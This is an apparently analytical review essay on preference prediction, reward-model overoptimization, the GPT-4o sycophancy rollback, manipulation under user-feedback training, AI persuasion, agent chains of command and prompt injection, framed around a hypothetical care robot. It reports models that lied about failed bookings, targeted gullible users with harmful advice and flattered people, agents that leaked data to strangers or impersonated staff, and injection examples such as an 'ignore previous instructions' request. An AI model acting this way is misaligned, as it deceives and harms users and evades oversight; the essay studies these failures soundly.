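Most studies from 2026 found the same pattern. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment but reveal little about who departs from it. They point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality from people's writing. Most of the models stayed close to generic expectations about how people score, and GPT-4 was only a partial exception.

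Two results are more encouraging. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from a national survey that had asked each person hundreds of questions. On 183 held-back questions, the best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed more often with the generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%).

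The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their predictions on held-back questions from the same survey as their data, and a person's answers about work or family reveal a lot about the rest. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about situations that the earlier answers didn't cover. They also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation from any setup was 0.23, so a better model alone doesn't seem to close the gap.

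### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model specifically to predict human choices. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each record describes in ordinary language what one participant read, saw and did. In one task, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from the points they get. Given the record up to a certain point, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

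The model appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that the model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' mathematical models did in 159 of 160 experiments. The model also did well on tasks it had not seen, including familiar games with a new story.

Critics questioned how Centaur made its predictions. People's successive choices are related. For example, someone who has just pressed the left button may tend to press it again. A model can exploit such habits without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without the description of the task. On other tasks, when Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices, Centaur did worse than those models.

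In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still outperformed the psychologists' models on all four when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and doesn't really understand instructions, though they note that it did best with the original text.

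The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than the other tests. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the record showed participants pressing other keys as well, so a good predictor would learn to ignore an instruction that the participant was plainly not following. The other tests matter for Ms. A because habits that predict her ordinary days well are a poor guide to her first week in a hospital, where she has no earlier choices to repeat.

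In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including Zhu, later collected data from 208,021 participants and tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training set. Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, by a modest 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is evidence that Centaur learned something general, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, because people probably repeat and alternate choices in similar ways across many tasks.

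The same study found that adding facts such as age, education and psychiatric diagnoses made almost no difference to a language model's predictions of individual choices, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. It also found that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this effect has grown in newer models. A robot that runs on such an assistant may predict what a sensible person would do when Ms. A is about to do something else.

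Training models on human behavior hasn't solved the problem of individual differences either. Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur that did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on Llama, an older model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly found that general-purpose models from the leading companies predict individuals best, while models trained on behavior match the spread of responses across a population well.

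Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than predicting a whole day. Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict each next response well when it is given the real ones before it, but still fail to produce plausible behavior when it continues from its own output. The imitation model in the Minecraft experiment had this problem. A robot that plans months of Ms. A's life has to rely on long forecasts of this kind.

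Finally, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behavior without proposing a mechanism for it, and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. This isn't a defect in a forecast, but it means that even a perfect Centaur would leave the robot with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling Ms. A's goals from her mistakes.

### Whom the models predict less well

Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, or moderate political views. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, reports that AI estimates of public opinion tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less accurately than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree.

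More information about each person reduces some of these gaps. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, simulations given only demographic facts were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted education group than for the worst. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this gap to 2.7 points, less than the 3.5-point difference in how consistently the groups answered. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

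Ms. A's age may even make her easier to predict. In the original simulations, the interview version was most accurate for people aged 75 or over, at 68.7%, and least accurate for those aged 35 to 44, at 64.2%. However, the oldest participant was 84, and everyone had to complete a two-hour interview in English and two rounds of online tests. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. These results are weak evidence of how accurate predictions would be for someone who cannot speak after a stroke, the person for whom a robot would most need them.

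### Why prediction has a lower ceiling than identification

The participants' own consistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. After two weeks, they repeated only about 79% of their survey answers, and 74% of those about confidence in institutions. Much of this inconsistency is random error, since few of them can have changed their minds in that time. The General Social Survey has also questioned some people three times at two-year intervals, which lets researchers separate random error from real changes of opinion. On a scale where 1 means no random error, they estimated an average reliability of 0.73 for the questions that the two studies share, and 0.57 for those about race and immigration.

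However, a model can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own. Suppose Ms. A has no firm opinion about a new bus route and says yes 80% of the time, at random. Two of her answers will match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which gives it an adjusted score of 80 ÷ 68, or 118%. No model can do better than 80% on this question, because her answers are random. Several questions in the original study have adjusted scores slightly above 100%.

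The way someone presents a choice also affects the answer. People tend to accept whichever option is already selected, and adding a more extreme option can make them switch to the one now in the middle. Peng and colleagues' twins failed to reproduce either effect in new experiments. They did strongly favor preselected options in a classic experiment, probably because their training data included the published result. If Ms. A says yes to a walk when the robot suggests it and no when the robot merely mentions the weather, she may have no single preference for the robot to predict. A robot could also exploit this by choosing whichever wording gets the answer that suits it.

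Ms. A's preferences can also change permanently, so a model that was accurate when she was interviewed last spring may be wrong now. The simulations also draw further conclusions from facts in the interview, so a relative who answered a few questions for her could distort predictions on subjects that nobody had discussed.

Identification doesn't have these limits, because Ms. A is the same person on the days she says yes and the days she says no. If a picture is too blurred to identify her, a better camera will usually solve the problem, but better data won't reveal an answer she hasn't decided on.

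### Comparing the two kinds of score

Re-identification and survey prediction have different baselines, so a rank-1 accuracy of 96% on the first and a score of 72% on the second don't show that recognition works better. A blind guess among 70 people is right about 1% of the time, while always giving the most common survey answer is right 57% of the time. The highest possible scores also differ. A fairer comparison is how much of its performance each kind of system keeps in new conditions.

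On unfamiliar cameras, the DiffReID recognizer kept 86% of its rank-1 accuracy on one dataset and 56% on a harder one. No study of prediction measures exactly the same thing, but several suggest large losses. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 in new studies, about a third of the 0.59 that Kinzinger and Hartmann found on questions from a familiar survey, though the people and models also differed. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report a similar drop for whole populations. Their AI estimates came within about two percentage points of real polls on presidential approval and voting intentions, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with a survey company that has a commercial interest in this result, but the result fits the academic findings.

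These losses are also harder to notice than a recognizer's. If the preference model in Ms. A's robot lost all its information about her and predicted the average person's answers instead, its adjusted score on a survey like Park and colleagues' would still be about 73%. Most of its guesses would be reasonable, and its mistakes would mainly involve the preferences that set her apart from other people.

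## Language models trained on predicted approval

Companies that develop chatbots use the prediction strategy on a very large scale and, unlike the researchers who simulated survey answers, optimize against their predictions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a preference model, called a reward model, to score an AI's outputs during training. They then train a language model to write answers that score well. RLHF has made chatbots much more useful, and it has also produced the best evidence of what happens when a system searches for outputs that a preference model rates highly.

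### Fitting a reward model to choices

Annotators, usually paid, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a score, *r*. The scores imply a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. If both score 2, it is 50%. The formula is the noisily rational model with two options and a β of 1, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same 73% as Ms. A's tea and coffee.

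During training, the reward model's penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the option the annotator picked. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over thousands of choices.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model therefore can't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. If Ms. A asks whether she can stop taking her heart pills and both answers are bad, the annotator still has to pick one, and the reward model learns to score that one higher.

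This data is easy to collect because an annotator's choice takes about a minute and a user's click on a thumbs-up button costs the company nothing. But the annotator judges only the answer, and nobody checks a month later what happened to the person who took the advice.

### How optimization spoils the score

A developer can use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

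*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize with either method before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

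They measured optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those of the original language model. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true score followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a *d* of about 1.2 and a true score of 0.83. The true score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, *d* is 3 and the true score has fallen to 0.75, although the small reward model rates the chosen answer higher than those chosen from fewer answers.

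Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which fits the formula *d*(α − β log *d*).

Well-behaved random noise in the reward model would not explain the fall in the true score, because choosing more strictly would then still improve that score, only more slowly than the reward model predicts. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise is less well behaved or something besides noise is wrong. One plausible cause is that training creates a distribution shift. The reward model learned from the original system's answers, and optimization moves the system toward answers that no annotator, real or simulated, has compared.

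Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its original answers, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve the true score for the same amount of movement, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

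These experiments are from the GPT-3 era, and the gold model was itself an imperfect imitation of human judges. They show that a learned score can diverge from the judgments it was trained on, but not how soon this happens with today's much larger reward models. Researchers have since looked for ways to make reward models harder to exploit, such as combining several. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found such combinations reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

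### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was too agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

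OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

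The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured user approval, and training on user approval had caused the problem. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will flatter them, and a trial that counts clicks will show an improvement. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

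OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics are good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and announce even small updates. These changes give human judgment a larger role in release decisions, which seems right, but they don't change what the score measures.

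Millions of people could see this mild failure, and OpenAI reversed it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. The obvious remedy is to adapt the model to each user, but it can then fail differently with each one, which makes the failure much harder to see.

### Learning whom to manipulate

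Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model learns directly from users' ratings and only some users are easy to exploit. They used simulated users because experimenting on real ones would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for users struggling with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new model.

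When every simulated user rewarded bad advice, the model learned within a few rounds to give it. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever, and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

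The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model saw notes describing these users as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist, and everyone else as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and give the rest appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why training leads a model to target exploitable users. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and rate harmful encouragement 10, while everyone else rates it 2. All users rate good advice 7. A model that encourages everyone averages 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.16, and one that gives everyone good advice averages 7. A model that encourages only the exploitable users and gives the rest good advice averages 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.06, the highest possible. A company watching the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.06, but training on individual conversations still favors this targeting.

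To target exploitable users, the model needs its own way to identify them, and almost any clue is enough. When the notes differed only in saying that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the pattern faster than it had learned to target gullible people. In another test, half of the users were exploitable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. With the ratings in the example above, encouragement has the higher expected rating whenever the model's estimated probability that a user is exploitable exceeds 62.5%, so it can be expected to encourage some users who aren't exploitable.

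Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed standard safety training into every round. Even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- They had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

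Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted the 2%. The model's written reasoning didn't help much either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study has clear limits. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some users exploitable, and parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The models were small, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The most important result doesn't depend on these details, because it requires only that a few real people reward advice that is bad for them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

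Paid annotators offer some protection because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. Ms. A's robot could learn tricks that work on her in particular, since it would know her fears, her habits and when she gets tired, and she would be giving the ratings. A relative, like the nephew with her remote control, could also give the ratings in her place.

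### Whose preferences count when the AI can change them

The simulated users in this study kept the same preferences throughout, and the model only exploited them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the harder case in which an AI can change what a person wants. It extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning by tracking the person's state of mind, θ, alongside the state of the world. θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another. The AI's actions affect which θ comes next.

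In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, he rates being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and as a believer he rates each further one at +100. Suppose he rates doing nothing at 0 and the AI has three turns. If it shows him a conspiracy theory each time, the verdict depends on who judges:

- By Bob's preferences at the start, the total is −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
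- By his preferences at each moment, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- By his preferences at the end, it is 100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

Systems already in use resemble the last two rules. A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen evaluates each moment by the user's state of mind at that moment. RLHF is closer to evaluating by the final state of mind, because the annotator rates an answer after reading it. If the answer has persuaded or flattered the annotator, that affects the rating.

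An AI that plans further ahead has more reason to use some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a robot could spend a week wearing down Ms. A's interest in going out, losing 100 points once, and that she would then rate her days at 6 instead of 5. The robot would make up the loss after 100 days and then gain a point a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can have one of two sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

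Making the AI shortsighted doesn't prevent all manipulation, because some of it works immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that accounts for later effects has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts:

| Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
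| The person's at the end | Ignores any objections the person had beforehand |
| The person's at the start | Holds people to wishes they may have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Prevents the AI from helping people improve on that path |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and still permits quick manipulation |
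| One set that someone has chosen as correct | Requires someone to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |

When Hibbard froze people's values, he used the rule that judges by the person's preferences at the start. This rule holds people to old wishes, and it can also push them away from those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is.

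Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves. It lets the AI act only if none of the person's possible selves would consider the result worse than having no AI at all. This is the safest of the eight rules. But in Bob's case the natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing, and it would also do nothing in many cases where people would welcome help.

No formula based on these quantities can settle the matter, because harmful and beneficial influence can produce the same numbers. Suppose Ms. A dreads the local day center and rates a visit at −100. After one visit she would have friends there and rate each further visit at +100, which exactly matches Bob's numbers. Most people would want the robot to encourage Ms. A to go once but would not want the AI to convert Bob, yet any rule that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike. The cases differ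 in how the change comes about and whether the new preferences are based on something true, and someone has to judge that.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better prediction would not remove the difficulty. They take some comfort in how routinely people help friends and children through such changes without a theory of how to do it. That hope is reasonable for a robot that suggests the day center and accepts a refusal, but less so for one trained with a reward for every extra point in Ms. A's ratings.

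### How easily AI can change people's minds

How dangerous these incentives are depends partly on how far a machine can move people. In conversations where it openly sets out to persuade, it can move them further than human experts can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that first appeared in June, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated:

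| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

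The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A robot that talks would face a similar limit, because Ms. A can only listen so fast.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the shift GPT-4o had caused remained a month later. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

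Covert influence looks much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

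Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't shown up in the real world. Both points are reassuring about elections, but less so about a robot that lives with someone, because it can raise a subject at any time, and Ms. A's view of whether she needs a walk may be less settled than her view of economic policy. No experiment described here tested either possibility.

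A system that learns from approval can also win it without changing anyone's mind. GPT-4o got thumbs-up ratings by agreeing with people, and the simulated gamblers already wanted permission to gamble. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) suggests that approval can be a poor guide to the truth even when opinions do change. In its experiment, people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could shift belief substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against it. A reward model trained on those ratings would have scored the misleading version higher.

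Simple defenses worked fairly well in this experiment. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the false beliefs. Disclosure also helped in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), where some participants saw a card before the conversation that said the chatbot aimed to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues studied, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. This defense works when a person has told the machine whom to persuade and of what. A robot that had learned from Ms. A's ratings to steer her toward whatever she approves of most easily would have no such instructions to disclose.

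## AI agents that must tell who is giving the orders

Many language models now work as agents that can read email, open files, run programs and spend money for someone. An agent has to work out whose orders to follow, usually from text, account names and passwords, without a face or voice. Suppose the software in Ms. A's robot also handles her mail, and it receives a message signed with her daughter's name asking for a copy of Ms. A's prescription. Her daughter could have written it, but a thief could have written the same message.

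### How laboratories rank instructions

The companies that make these models publish rules about whom a model should obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root: fixed rules from OpenAI that nobody can override in a conversation
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age
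3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model
4. User: requests from the person using the application
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override
6. No authority: quoted text, images, web pages and other results from tools

Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor that may only give hints. A student tells it to ignore its previous instructions and solve the problem, but the model should keep giving hints.

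Someone higher up can give authority to text on the lowest level. If Ms. A tells her robot to do whatever the hospital's letter asks, the letter carries her authority. OpenAI warns that an attacker may have changed such a document since the user last looked at it.

OpenAI reorganized these rules in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new version keeps a chain of command and, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), adds a part on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions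 and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Both require the model to recognize who has authority and then predict what that person meant.

Anthropic's rules are similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so either can be another AI.

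Writing these rules takes little work compared with collecting millions of human judgments, but the rules rank roles, and the model learns each message's role from a label that the application attaches beforehand. The label shows which channel the message came through, not who typed it. OpenAI concedes that in some applications the model "has no way of knowing whether there exists an end user" separate from the developer. If Ms. A's nephew picks up her unlocked phone, his messages carry her label and her authority, so the difficult part of recognition, establishing who is typing, depends on the phone's lock rather than the model.

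### Agents that obeyed strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when several people can reach them. They set up six agents with email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands, and gave each one an owner. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

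The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who didn't own them, even when the requests served no purpose for the owner. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned the stranger. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked directly, but later disclosed it along with a bank account number. A further case involved people impersonating the owner.

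One failure harmed the owner more than anyone else. A researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the provider's website. He also had to reinstall the email software by hand.

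The agents could tell to some extent whom they worked for. When a stranger asked one agent to arrange a meeting with its owner, it treated the request as suspicious and refused, but during the exchange it gave the stranger the owner's private email address.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of what can go wrong, and they don't give failure rates. They used early-stage software with very few restrictions, and the underlying models now have newer versions. But the agents in these cases mostly judged the request and paid little attention to the person making it, which a better model wouldn't necessarily fix. Judging the request works when it is obviously harmful, but most of what Ms. A would want to keep private sounds harmless, even information a burglar could use, such as what time the nurse leaves.

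### Instructions hidden in documents

An attacker can give an agent orders without talking to it. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows it when it reads the document for some other reason. The instruction may be invisible to people, such as white text on a white page.

Injection works because a language model receives the label, the user's request and the contents of every document as one long sequence of text. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and the model learns in training to give more weight to what follows some markers than others. But this is only a learned tendency. Nothing in the network keeps commands and data apart, so a sentence phrased as a command can act like one wherever it appears. The model interprets the sentence correctly but attributes it to the wrong speaker, much as a camera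 system can mistake a stranger for Ms. A.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to tell who gave an instruction. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for help with an email summarizing it. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward them to an outside address. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether the user really meant the last line. The pasted text has no quotation marks, so the label doesn't show who wrote the line. The only clue is that someone who wants to share productivity tips is unlikely to also want to send out Social Security numbers.

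Here a prediction about the user makes up for a failure to recognize the speaker. This is a useful second check, but it catches only requests that are out of character for the user. It would miss a forged line in a hospital letter that gives a new phone number for Ms. A's doctor, because she would find nothing strange about it.

Anthropic has published success rates for injection attacks on an agent that works in a web browser. In August 2025, the attacks succeeded in 23.6% of test cases without special safeguards and in 11.2% with them. By November 2025, attacks on a newer model with better safeguards succeeded about 1% of the time in a different test. The company still considered that rate a meaningful risk. An agent that reads a lot will encounter many attacks. If each has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,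 or about 63%.

Limiting what the agent can do for anyone is a more dependable defense. The *Model Spec* calls for an agreed scope that covers which tools an agent may use, how much it may spend, and how long it may work before it must stop and ask again. If Ms. A's robot has no access to her bank account, no hidden sentence can make it send money. Designers could also require her approval for risky actions, but OpenAI points out that people who get too many requests learn to approve them automatically.

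### Machines that pass as people

An agent might hold a conversation to find out at least whether it is dealing with a person. This is the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and decides whether the other party is human. The test used to be a reasonable way to identify people, because early chatbots were quickly recognizable as machines.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, cite a large public experiment from that year in which people chatted briefly with a stranger. They recognized other humans 73% of the time and mistook bots for humans 40% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges thought GPT-4 was human in 54% of conversations and correctly identified real humans in 67%.

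*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder version of the test. Each judge spent five minutes chatting with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, and the judges picked it 73% of the time. They picked Llama 3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time.

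A result of 50% would mean that the judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is worse than chance. A system that served whichever party the judges picked would have served GPT-4.5 instead of the real person almost three times out of four. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so a short conversation is probably an even weaker test now.

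The number of bots matters as well as how convincing they are. At the error rates from the 2023 experiment, if half of the strangers who write to Ms. A's robot are bots, a stranger who seems human is human 65% of the time (0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.40)). If bots outnumber people nine to one, the figure falls to 17%. Bots could outnumber people because sending more messages costs a bot's owner almost nothing.

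The robot could ask who is giving the orders. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, introduced RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. But if the one giving orders is a machine, its answer only helps if it is honest, and some agents have impersonated people without anyone wanting them to. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. They didn't get any private data.

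### Proof of personhood

If conversation can't separate people from machines, people could use digital credentials to prove they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that do this without revealing who the person is. The proposal relies on two things the researchers expected to remain hard for AI: appearing in person and breaking strong cryptography. Advances in robotics could make the first easier, and advances in mathematics the second.

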